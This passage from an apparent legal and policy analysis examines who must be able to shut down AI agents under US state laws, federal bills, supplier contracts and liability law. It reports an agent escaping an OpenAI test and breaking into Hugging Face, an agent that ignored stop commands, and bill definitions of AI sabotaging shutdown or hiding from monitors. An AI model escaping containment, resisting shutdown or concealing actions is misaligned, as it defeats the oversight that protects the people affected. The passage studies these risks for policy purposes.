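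Newsom remained open to regulation. He wrote in his veto message that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols and that a California-only law might well be justified if it rested on evidence. The message never mentions the shutdown clause, and Newsom didn't complain about open-source models or argue that the duty belonged to someone other than the developer. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described the duty as turning off models that companies directly control, so its final, narrower form was public knowledge. The veto is therefore poor evidence that shutdown duties for developers are unworkable, though Newsom's silence doesn't show that he approved of this one.

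His criticism of the thresholds has some merit, because falling prices would have let increasingly capable models stay below the $100 million threshold. Following his point about context would mean regulating AI according to its use, which would require putting duties on the companies that choose the use, as the EU did. A hospital's agent might then need a stop button even if it ran on a small model.

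Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations, TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports. He returned the following year with SB 53, and a version before the Assembly required much less of developers. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have required them to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but not to have that ability.

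## American laws and bills since SB 1047

Before SB 53 became law, California's legislators dropped even its requirement that developers disclose whether they could shut down their models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, the requirement covered shutdowns during a critical incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control that injured someone. Even a public admission that a developer had no way to shut down its model would have been useful to a hospital choosing a model for its agents, for example.

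### What California and New York enacted

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A company would satisfy this requirement whether it wrote that it would disable the model at once or that it would convene a committee.

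Large developers must follow their own frameworks, though, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A developer that promises in its framework to keep a tested shutdown procedure must therefore keep one, but it was free to leave the promise out. SB 1047 would also have let developers decide when to use a shutdown switch, but it would have required them to have one.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. Developers must publish their safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours, but they don't have to be able to shut a model down. Under either state's law, officials may learn fairly quickly that a developer has lost control of a model but find that nobody has prepared a way to stop it.

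### Montana's rule for deployers

Montana's Right to Compute Act, also from 2025, puts its duty on the deployer. Most of the act limits the government's power to restrict private use of computers, but one section covers critical infrastructure, such as a water system, that an AI system controls wholly or partly.

As first introduced, the bill would have required the deployer to be able to disable the AI system's control and return the infrastructure to human control within a reasonable time. This shutdown duty was sensible because a water utility, for example, knows which pumps its agent runs and what would happen if they stopped. The enacted text requires only a "reasonable" risk management policy, which the deployer develops after deploying the system.

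The policy must take account of a recognised standard, such as the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That framework recommends having a way to disengage or deactivate an AI system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, so a utility that follows it closely will have a stop procedure. Montana's act places the duty on a suitable party, the deployer, but greatly weakens it by requiring deployers only to consider such guidance.

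### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an agent escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into the open-model site Hugging Face. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that the agent combined OpenAI's GPT with a model the company had not yet released. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced attacks, to measure their hacking ability. The company called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised stronger protections around future tests.

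OpenAI had trained the models, built the agent and run it, so it needed no other company's permission to stop it. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after the behaviour had come to light, and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. If Hawley has the sequence right, OpenAI did not decide to stop, and a law that only required it to have a shutdown switch would not have made it do so.

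On 2 September OpenAI wrote to two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities. OpenAI plans for monitoring software to respond in tiers, and eventually to shut down an agent without waiting for a person when the problem is severe. The company did not give the two lawmakers the logs of the breach, according to *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026).

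Automation would remove the half-hour that staff now have to check an alert, so the software would also act on false alarms. In one of OpenAI's own tests, a false alarm does little more than interrupt an experiment. If the same system were applied to customers' agents, a false alarm might halt a payroll, so a developer should want much stronger evidence before it lets software stop those agents.

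### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The copy on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, which may explain why its wording does not fit the breach well.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives most of the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the agency would have to issue rules requiring every "covered entity" to keep the technical capability to do four things:

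- stop inference, the computation by which a trained model produces its output
- terminate users' access
- suspend access for an account, a user or a "use pattern" that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk
- shut the technology down

The bill doesn't define how shutting down differs from stopping inference. SB 1047's full shutdown covered training, and the fourth capability might too, but the bill never mentions training.

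The third capability is the narrower switch that SB 1047 lacked. It applies to a risk of a serious incident and to any violation of the law or the company's terms. Developer A would therefore have to be able to suspend Firm B's account without withdrawing the model from everyone else. Suspending the account would still stop the agents of all Firm B's clients, but a use pattern can be much narrower than an account. If somebody gave Developer A the fraudster's bank account number, Developer A could refuse every request containing it, which would stop the false payments without blocking the genuine ones.

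CISA would also have to consider requiring graduated measures for use when there is evidence of a credible risk. A company might slow the model down, limit its users' access or computing power, disable one capability, suspend the model or shut it down. It might also move operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version, which would help customers most because their agents could finish what they had started. But the bill would only require CISA to consider these measures, along with the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure. A press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says that companies would have to be able to "throttle" their systems, but the bill lists throttling only as a measure for CISA to consider.

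The text doesn't specify how quickly a switch must work, require companies to test one, or mention leaving agents in a safe state. CISA could cover all of this in its rules. Within 180 days, it would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI.

### Which companies the bill would cover

An entity is covered if it meets three requirements. It must operate a covered technology or a system that incorporates one. It must make "such technology" available to others through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. A covered technology is an AI system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices.

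The press release speaks of "developers", but the definition never asks who trained the model. Applied to five kinds of company, it gives these results:

| Company | Operates the model or a system containing it | Offers it to others | Earns $500 million from it | Would the bill apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab with a paid API | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its models count together | Yes |
| Cloud operator reselling a lab's model | Yes | Yes | Depends on sales | Yes, above the revenue line |
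| Large company selling agents built on a lab's model | Yes | Arguable | Depends on what counts | Unclear |
| Company using an agent internally | Yes | No | No | No |
| Publisher of open weights with no hosted service | No, unless it also runs the model | Probably not | No | No |

The bill might not cover even a frontier lab's new models right away. Suppose Developer A released a model in June 2026. It earned nothing from that model in 2025, so if each model is a separate technology, the bill would not apply to the new one until January 2027 at the earliest. Users have had the least time to find flaws in a new model, and Fable 5 had been out for three days when the government acted. Counting all of a lab's models together would solve the problem, and CISA could specify this in the yearly update to the definitions that the bill requires.

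Whether the bill applies to the cloud operator depends on "gross revenue". Suppose customers pay Cloud C $600 million a year for Developer A's model, and Cloud C passes on $450 million to Developer A. Cloud C's gross revenue is presumably the full $600 million, so the bill would apply to it even though it keeps only $150 million. Both companies would then need a switch. That makes sense for a marketplace, because Developer A would otherwise have to ask Cloud C to cut off the model. If Cloud C only rents a server to Firm D, it would have no duty under the bill, because it sells computing, not the model.

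The large software company is the hardest case. Suppose it sells $2 billion worth of agents a year, all running on Developer A's model. It clearly operates a system that incorporates the model. But its customers use the agent and may never send requests to the model directly, so one could argue that the company doesn't make "such technology" available to them. However, the bill defines an AI system to include software that operates autonomously by using AI, which describes an agent. The agent itself would then be a covered technology if the $100 million spent on training the underlying model counts towards the agent's development.

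The broader reading is better policy. The software company controls the harness, so it can stop one customer's agent without affecting the others, and with $2 billion in sales it can afford the engineering. It could not shut down Developer A's model for users outside its own product. The duty to stop inference fits this limit because it covers the technology "of such covered entity". A court or CISA would have to read the other three duties the same way.

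Firm B would be exempt on any reading because its revenue is far too small. Firm D would also be exempt, as would a bank that ran ten thousand agents for its own staff, because neither offers the technology to anyone else. A lab's internal use of a model it has never sold would be exempt for the same reason.

The bill probably doesn't cover a company that only publishes weights. Such a company doesn't run the model for anyone, a download is not obviously similar to an interface or a hosted service, and the company earns little from it directly. But a publisher that also makes $500 million by selling access to its own hosted copy would have to be able to "shut down such technology". Unlike the final text of SB 1047, the bill doesn't limit this duty to copies the company controls. Read literally, it might include copies on other people's computers, which no publisher can shut down. The same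 question arises for models inside closed military networks. CISA must consider how companies make their weights available when it updates the definitions, so it could add the limit, but it would be safer for Congress to write it into the bill.

### Emergency orders

Companies would have to have a switch, and the government could order them to use it. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security would determine whether a "covered incident" had occurred. If so, the Secretary could order the company to take proportionate action, which might include using any of the four capabilities.

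The bill lists four kinds of incident, which count only if they happen outside structured testing. In the first, an AI system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down. In the second, it conceals a capability or action from the software that monitors it. In the third, it does something that neither its developer nor its operator intended and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

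An incident can count as loss of control however little harm it does. The personal agent that kept deleting Summer Yue's emails after she told it to stop might qualify, if the model behind it cost enough to develop. Orders must be proportionate, which should prevent the government from shutting down a model over deleted emails, but companies would have to report such incidents within 15 days, and there could be a great many. The invoice agent would probably not qualify, because it is pursuing the goal that Firm D gave it and a fraudster has deceived it about where to send the money.

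After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, confirm that it had complied, and notify operators and users "to the extent practicable" of how the order might affect them. Developer A could notify its customer, Firm B, but Firm D would hear only if Firm B passed the message on. The bill doesn't require notice before the stop, so Firm D might first learn of the order when its agent failed halfway through a payment.

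A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Customers would have no right of appeal under the bill, though some might lose more from a stop than the developer would.

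The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million for each day it violated the act, and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A year without a working switch could cost a company $730 million, more than the revenue that brings it under the bill. A company would not be fined for a minor violation or technical defect that it corrected within 30 days of discovering it.

### Whether the bill covers the incidents that its sponsors cite

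Lieu's office says the bill "addresses the problems" behind the breach at Hugging Face and the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" for that order. A specific statute with an appeal procedure would be better than an improvised use of export controls, but the bill's emergency power probably covers neither event.

In June, Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had done what its users asked. It had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from a monitor or pursued a goal of its own, and nobody had reported deaths or large losses. The Secretary may issue an order only after an incident has occurred, so a dangerous weakness that nobody has yet exploited would not be enough. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised the bill for letting the government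 act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". That description is broader than the text, in which a credible risk is relevant only to the graduated measures that CISA must consider.

The July breach comes closer to the definition, but OpenAI would have two defences. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test, and the bill excludes structured testing. It also notes that the model was unreleased, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. The government could reply to the first defence that the bill defines red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it to find its flaws) as happening in a controlled environment, which an agent inside Hugging Face's systems has left. This is a good argument, but the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.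 The second defence is harder for the government to answer, because OpenAI had no customers for the model.

Congress could easily close both gaps by stating that an escape from a test counts as an incident and by extending the duty to models that a covered company uses only internally. Tests in which developers ask a model to attack computers are among the most likely places for a dangerous escape, so they need a shutdown switch at least as much as a product does.

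### The sponsors' case and its critics

Lieu and Moran mainly argue that companies are moving from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions, while no law requires anyone to be able to intervene. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, says that "no law guarantees" that the makers of the most powerful models can shut them down. That accurately describes American law, given what California and New York enacted. Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported such a requirement. The poll is weak evidence of support for this particular bill, because the institute campaigns for AI regulation and few respondents would say they oppose an off switch.

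Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers that can monitor and stop their agents will win customers in riskier markets. If that is true, the largest companies will build shutdown switches anyway, and the law would mostly affect those that tried to save money on them. In an August interview republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), Lieu argued for passing the bill within the year because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies. The companies that host such models are the ones that can comply with the bill.

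Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act answers the first question more clearly than this suggests, at least in emergencies, because it specifies which Secretary may give the order and which company must obey it. Outside emergencies, it leaves the decision entirely to the company. A lab with a fully working switch could knowingly leave a harmful agent running without violating the bill, as long as it reported the incident in time.

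The bill handles their second question worst. "Such technology" could mean a single model, a family of models or an agent, and the text doesn't settle whether it includes copies that other companies host. Whether an order to shut down Developer A's model binds Cloud C would depend on whether Cloud C was the covered entity "at issue". Ten deaths is a clear threshold for justifying a stop, but pursuing an unintended goal is not, because nearly every malfunction of an agent could fit that description.

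Other critics fear that the switch itself would be dangerous. An opinion article in CyberScoop compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let unauthorised people exploit that access. The article concedes that the analogy has limits, and they are considerable. Under the bill, the government would send orders to companies, which already disable keys and accounts every day. It would not get a device for reaching into anyone's agent. An attacker who took over the companies' controls could already cut off thousands of customers. Still, a single command that halts an entire model would be an attractive target, so CISA's rules should require strong protection for it, such as approval by two people.

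The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario of the kind it attributes to science fiction, in which a rogue AI changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators, then attacks the power grid. A switch that depended on those passwords would be useless. The company would need a way to stop the model from outside, such as cutting the servers' network connection or power. If the company rents its servers, the cloud operator holds that control, but the bill gives the operator no duty unless it also sells the model.

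### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three broader proposals that would create a new regulator for frontier models in the Commerce Department. All three would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The duties would fall on frontier developers, and none of the provisions the paper describes would require a company like Firm D, or the seller of a small agent, to be able to shut an agent down.

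The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California), Scott Franklin (R-Florida) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) were among the backers of the version introduced on 23 July, the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's requirements increase with the developer's size and include risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports.

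The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents, including loss of control, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident. FRONTIER would give them 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the website LessWrong. Three of FRONTIER's four kinds of reportable incident don't require any harm, according to the commentary, which criticizes the bill for letting the government act only on large events. Officials would therefore hear early about an agent that had escaped its developer's control, but might not yet have the power to order it shut down.

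The July version would also have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision of 19 November would keep state laws that give people stronger protection. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Like FRONTIER, the bill relies on independent organisations to check the models. A licence can keep a dangerous model off the market, but if a fault appears only after thousands of companies have built agents on the model, somebody must be able to halt the copies already running.

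Hashim and colleagues describe the halting power of only one of the three, the SAFE AI Act. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally, so it would cover the unreleased model from the Hugging Face breach. The Commerce Secretary could block a release. The Secretary could also issue emergency halting orders for models that "pose a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

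That trigger can be met before any harm occurs, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act's requires an incident that has already happened. If the June claims about Fable 5 had been correct, officials could have used the SAFE AI power before anyone suffered harm. They could also use it on a mistaken warning, so it needs quick, independent review even more than the power in the AI Kill Switch Act does. The draft would also let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which might include a tested switch. The halting power would begin almost immediately, but most of the draft's other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the government could order a developer to stop a model without having ensured that the developer could do so.

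| Proposal | Who must act | How the government could stop a model | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A company that operates a costly model or a system containing one, offers it to others and earns $500 million from it | Homeland Security order after a covered incident | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for larger ones | Commerce Department could block a dangerous model | July version introduced; Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte |
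| MONITOR Act | Frontier developers | Refusal of approval before release | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Commerce Secretary could block a release or issue an emergency halting order | Discussion draft |

None of the four is law, and any bill that the present Congress hasn't passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Lieu wants a vote on his before then. "It can be done in a lame duck session," he told Bloomberg Government on 9 November, in an interview that Broadband Breakfast quotes. That is optimistic, because the bill is still in its first committee. His prospects improve in the next Congress, because Democrats will control the House from January and elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November.

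States may act before Congress. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, Gavin Newsom's administration in California published recommendations on 18 November for mandatory safety standards that would allow emergency shutdowns. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier. Neither SAFE AI nor Trahan's revision of FRONTIER would prevent California from adopting a stricter shutdown duty than the federal one.

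## What contracts and liability law assign

Contracts determine who may stop the invoice agent, because no statute does. Firm B accepts Developer A's terms of service when it opens an account, Firm D accepts Cloud C's terms when it rents a server, and Firm D has a separate contract with Firm B. The large suppliers write their own standard terms, and a furniture maker has little chance of changing them.

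### When a supplier may suspend a customer

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, let the company suspend a business customer if it reasonably believes its services are at risk or under attack. It may also do so if the customer or its users break Anthropic's rules, if the law prohibits the service, if providing the service would cost materially more, or if a supplier cuts Anthropic off.

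None of these grounds clearly fits the false payments. They don't endanger the model's servers, and Firm B and Firm D are honest. If Developer A used the same terms, it could argue that the agent was facilitating fraud, which Anthropic's rules prohibit, but that would apply a rule meant for fraudsters to their victim. Developer A could also end the contract without giving a reason, but only with 30 days' notice. The simplest solution would be to ask Firm B to agree to a suspension.

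A cloud operator may have a clearer right. AWS's customer agreement, updated in June 2026, lets AWS suspend a customer immediately if the customer's use poses a security risk to any third party, could expose a third party to liability or "could be fraudulent". Payments to a fraudster fit that wording much better. On these terms, Cloud C would have the firmest right to stop the agent, although it knows the least about what the agent is doing.

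An OpenAI agreement of May 2025 let the company suspend a customer's access when the law required it, when the customer broke the rules, or to prevent or end a "Security Emergency". If the problem came from one user of the customer's product, OpenAI could first ask the customer to suspend that user. It also had to make reasonable efforts to keep an emergency suspension narrow. Firm B could have responded to such a request by stopping one client's agent and leaving the others running. A newer agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms.

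| | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, May 2025 (since replaced) | AWS, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of suspension | Reasonable efforts to give written notice | Reasonable efforts to give notice beforehand, unless it is necessary to act without it | Suspension takes effect immediately upon notice |
| Who answers for activity under the account | Customer | Customer | Customer, even for unauthorised activity, unless AWS's own breach caused it |
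| Outsiders' claims that the customer must cover | Those related to its inputs or to certain breaches of the rules | Those related to its applications, its content or its breaches | Those concerning any use of the service |
| Who bears the loss from a suspension | Customer | Mostly the customer, under general limits on liability | Customer, who may also owe fees for the period |

All three agreements generally limit the supplier's liability to what the customer paid over twelve months, and exclude lost profits. If Firm B pays Developer A $60,000 a year, it could recover at most $60,000 for an ordinary breach of contract. Anthropic excludes all liability for a suspension.

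The customer is responsible even when the supplier runs the agent. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, make users of its personal agents, called Dots, responsible for what the agents do and buy. Users must supervise the agents in proportion to the possible consequences, monitor their accounts and promptly report payment errors to the bank. The section on Dots doesn't mention a stop control for either the user or OpenAI.

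### A right to stop without a duty

Under these agreements, the supplier "may" suspend an account, so Developer A could read a complaint about the invoice agent and leave the account open all weekend without breaching its contract with Firm B. Developer A would also rarely owe anything for suspending the account, so the contract gives it little financial reason to investigate carefully before deciding.

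Few terms require the customer to keep a working stop control. The clearest such duty is in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas. It applies when Claude, without human approval, controls equipment that could injure people, such as a vehicle or an industrial press. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and "stop it at any time". The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. This second requirement is valuable because it prepares the equipment in case Anthropic itself cuts off access.

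This duty doesn't apply to the invoice agent, which moves money and doesn't operate machinery. Firm B's recruitment agent would come under a different part of the policy if it ran on Claude. A qualified person would have to review each rejection before it took effect, and candidates would have to be told that AI was involved. Anthropic's customers therefore already have to provide a form of human oversight that the AI Act doesn't yet require, but they don't have to provide a stop button.

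Microsoft came closer to a general duty in the April 2025 version of its code of conduct for business customers. Anyone using its AI services to build a system that acts with little or no human intervention must ensure "adequate human user controls" to monitor it, detect anomalies and intervene when appropriate. The code stresses sensitive or irreversible actions that may cause harm. A bank transfer is a good example, so Firm B would have to give Firm D some means of intervening if it used a model from Microsoft. The code doesn't set a response time or require a rehearsal.

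Under the AWS agreement, a customer that learns one of its own users has caused a breach must suspend that user immediately. If Firm B hosted its clients' agents on AWS, it would have to cut off a client once it learned that the client was using an agent for fraud. The duty applies only to breaches, so it wouldn't cover every malfunction.

Suppliers can enforce these duties by closing the customer's account, but they have little reason to check a paying customer's stop control before something goes wrong. Firm D generally can't enforce a contract between Firm B and Microsoft. Firm D would do better to write the duty into its own contract with Firm B, requiring a tested stop control and a telephone number that somebody answers at weekends, and setting a higher limit on liability if either fails.

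### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Contracts can't remove an injured person's rights under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive. The directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it treats software as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud.

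The EU's new Product Liability Directive originally covered products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, but a correction changed this to after 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Member states have until 9 December to adopt the rules in national law. Less than four months before that deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so.

Firm B would be the manufacturer of the invoice agent, and Developer A would most likely be the manufacturer of the model, a component. If a defect in the model made the agent unsafe, an injured person could claim the full amount from either company. Developer A would escape liability if it proved that the fault lay in Firm B's design. If Firm B had instead used a free, open-source model published outside any commercial activity, Firm B, not the model's makers, would be liable for the model's defects.

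Under the directive, only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or loss of data that isn't used for work at all. A family could claim the cost of restoring photographs that a defective personal agent had deleted, but not "pure economic loss", which means losing money without any injury or damage to property or data.

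Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court could find that an agent capable of irreversible harm needs a stop control, though the directive doesn't mention one. The AI Act will make a defect easier to prove. If a product fails a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court must presume it defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Once the Act's high-risk duties apply, a patient injured by a medical agent without a stop button could rely on that presumption.

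### Does the power to intervene add liability?

Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software or a connected service still within their control. Under the directive, a product remains within the "manufacturer's control" while the manufacturer can supply updates, directly or through another company. Control also covers components and modifications that the manufacturer authorises others to supply or make.

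This exposes an agent builder to more liability. Suppose Firm B sells a family a household agent in January 2027, and an update in March disables its stop button. If the agent then destroys the family's photographs, Firm B can't defend itself by proving that the button worked in January. It could also be liable for failing to supply a security update that the agent needed to stay safe, though not if it supplied the update and the family neglected to install it.

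It is less certain whether a model developer has control. The power to revoke access isn't in the definition of control, and disabling a key isn't an update. But a developer that hosts its model probably has control anyway, because it can usually replace the model with a corrected version. A shutdown switch seems to add little to the case for control. This is good, because a rule that penalised developers for having a switch would encourage them to remove it.

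Shutting down an agent also carries some legal risk. A court may consider a recall or similar intervention when deciding whether a product was defective. But under the EU directive's preamble, an intervention shouldn't by itself create a presumption of a defect. Developer A could therefore withdraw a model as a precaution without conceding that it was defective.

### American law on failing to stop

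State courts make most American tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs other than breach of contract. There is little case law on companies that could have stopped an AI agent and didn't, so a court would have to reason from older rules.

To win a negligence case, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the loss. Under US law, a person who didn't create a danger generally has no duty to rescue strangers from it. Developer A would argue that the fraudster created the danger here. Firm D would reply that Developer A took part in the harm because its model requested every payment. A duty can also arise when a company takes on a protective task and others rely on it. If Developer A had publicly promised to investigate every complaint within an hour, ignoring one would be harder to excuse.

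A bigger obstacle is the economic loss rule, under which courts usually refuse tort claims for purely financial harm. California allows exceptions. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), its Supreme Court let a restaurant sue a building contractor whose delays had cost it business, even though they had no contract with each other. But in 2019 the same court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak recover lost income from the gas company. Developer A provides the same service to thousands of customers and has no particular dealings with Firm D, so the gas case is probably the closer match.

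If an agent physically injures somebody, the economic loss rule doesn't apply, and a complaint the developer ignored becomes much stronger evidence. The claimant might also sue under product liability law, arguing that a reasonable design would have included a stop control. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a chatbot app could be a product for claims about its design. She also let a claim proceed against Google as an alleged component maker. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

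Traditional product law rarely requires a seller to recall a product without a government order, though the seller may have to warn customers about dangers it discovers after the sale. That rule makes sense for a lawnmower, which the maker no longer controls, but it suits a hosted model badly because the developer supplies the model with each request and can refuse the next one.

Courts also have to decide how much supervision is reasonable. Noam Kolt warns in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that conventional monitoring may fail for agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret. A deployer could use this to argue that no employee could have caught the error. But a deployer that knows people can't keep up with its agent has more reason to install payment limits and an automatic stop. A court could treat the NIST framework's advice on deactivating AI systems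 as evidence of what a careful company does.

### A weekend that costs $400,000

Suppose the invoice agent pays 125 false invoices of $3,200 each, a total of $400,000, between 6 p.m. on Friday and 6 a.m. on Monday. Nobody at Firm D can stop the agent from home, and Firm B never supplied a stop control. At noon on Saturday, a timber merchant whose letterhead the fraudster copied sends Developer A a complaint with the name of Firm B's product and the fraudster's account number, but nobody reads it until Monday.

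The fraudster owes the money back but has probably disappeared. Firm D must still pay its real suppliers.

Firm D's best claim is against Firm B for breach of contract, but Firm B would need to have broken a term, such as a promise of suitable controls. If Firm B copied its suppliers' liability limits and Firm D pays it $24,000 a year, Firm D would recover at most $24,000, or 6 per cent of its loss. Firm D has no contract with Developer A, and under terms like those of AWS, Firm D would be responsible for everything that happened on its Cloud C account.

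The Product Liability Directive wouldn't cover Firm D's loss, because Firm D is a company and the loss is purely economic. National laws may still allow a claim based on fault. French law is relatively open to claims for purely economic loss, while German law usually requires injury, damage to property or a breach of a protective statute.

In an American negligence case, Developer A could be responsible only for payments that it should have prevented. If a careful company would have acted by six on Saturday evening, that excludes the $160,000 the agent had already paid out and leaves $240,000.

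Whether Developer A was careless depends partly on how precise its switch was. Under a test Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If the complaint had a one-in-five chance of being right, the expected benefit of acting was a fifth of $240,000, or $48,000. If the only option was to suspend Firm B's account, at an average cost of $500 to each of the firm's 300 clients, the precaution would have cost $150,000, and leaving the account open would have been reasonable. If Developer A could have spent a few hundred dollars to block every request containing the fraudster's account number, doing nothing would be very hard to defend.

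Even then, Firm D chose to run a payment agent all weekend without a way to stop it. If a court put 70 per cent of the blame on Firm D, California's rules would reduce its award from $240,000 to $72,000. In many other states, Firm D would receive nothing, because it would be more than half at fault.

| Rules | Who would answer to Firm D | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with Firm B | Firm B, probably up to a low limit | Fairly certain if the contract required a stop control; otherwise doubtful |
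| Developer A's terms of service | Nobody | Nearly certain |
| Product Liability Directive | Nobody | Nearly certain |
| National fault-based law in Europe | Possibly Firm B or Developer A | Uncertain; varies by country |
| American negligence law | Probably nobody; possibly Developer A for part of the loss | Uncertain |
| American product liability law | Nobody, because the loss is purely financial | Fairly certain |

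The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but it isn't law. Firm D would therefore most likely bear nearly all of the loss.

Firm B, a small software company, could still face a large bill if Firm D sued Developer A and won. Under terms like Anthropic's, a customer must cover outsiders' claims related to its own or its users' inputs, and the false invoices were inputs. The usual limit of twelve months' fees doesn't apply to this obligation. Its exceptions include fraud, wilful misconduct and violations of law by the developer, but don't expressly mention negligence. Courts often read such clauses narrowly when a company wants someone else to pay for its own negligence, so Firm B would have a reasonable defence against paying for Developer A's failure to read its email.

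## One duty-holder or several: the arguments tested

Firm D bears nearly all the loss from a weekend of false payments, although Firm B, Developer A and Cloud C could each have stopped at least part of its agent. Scholars, legislators and companies disagree about which of them should have had a duty to stop it. Some would put the duty on the model developer, some on the deployer, and some on several companies at once. Others would put it on whichever company could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

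### The case for the developer

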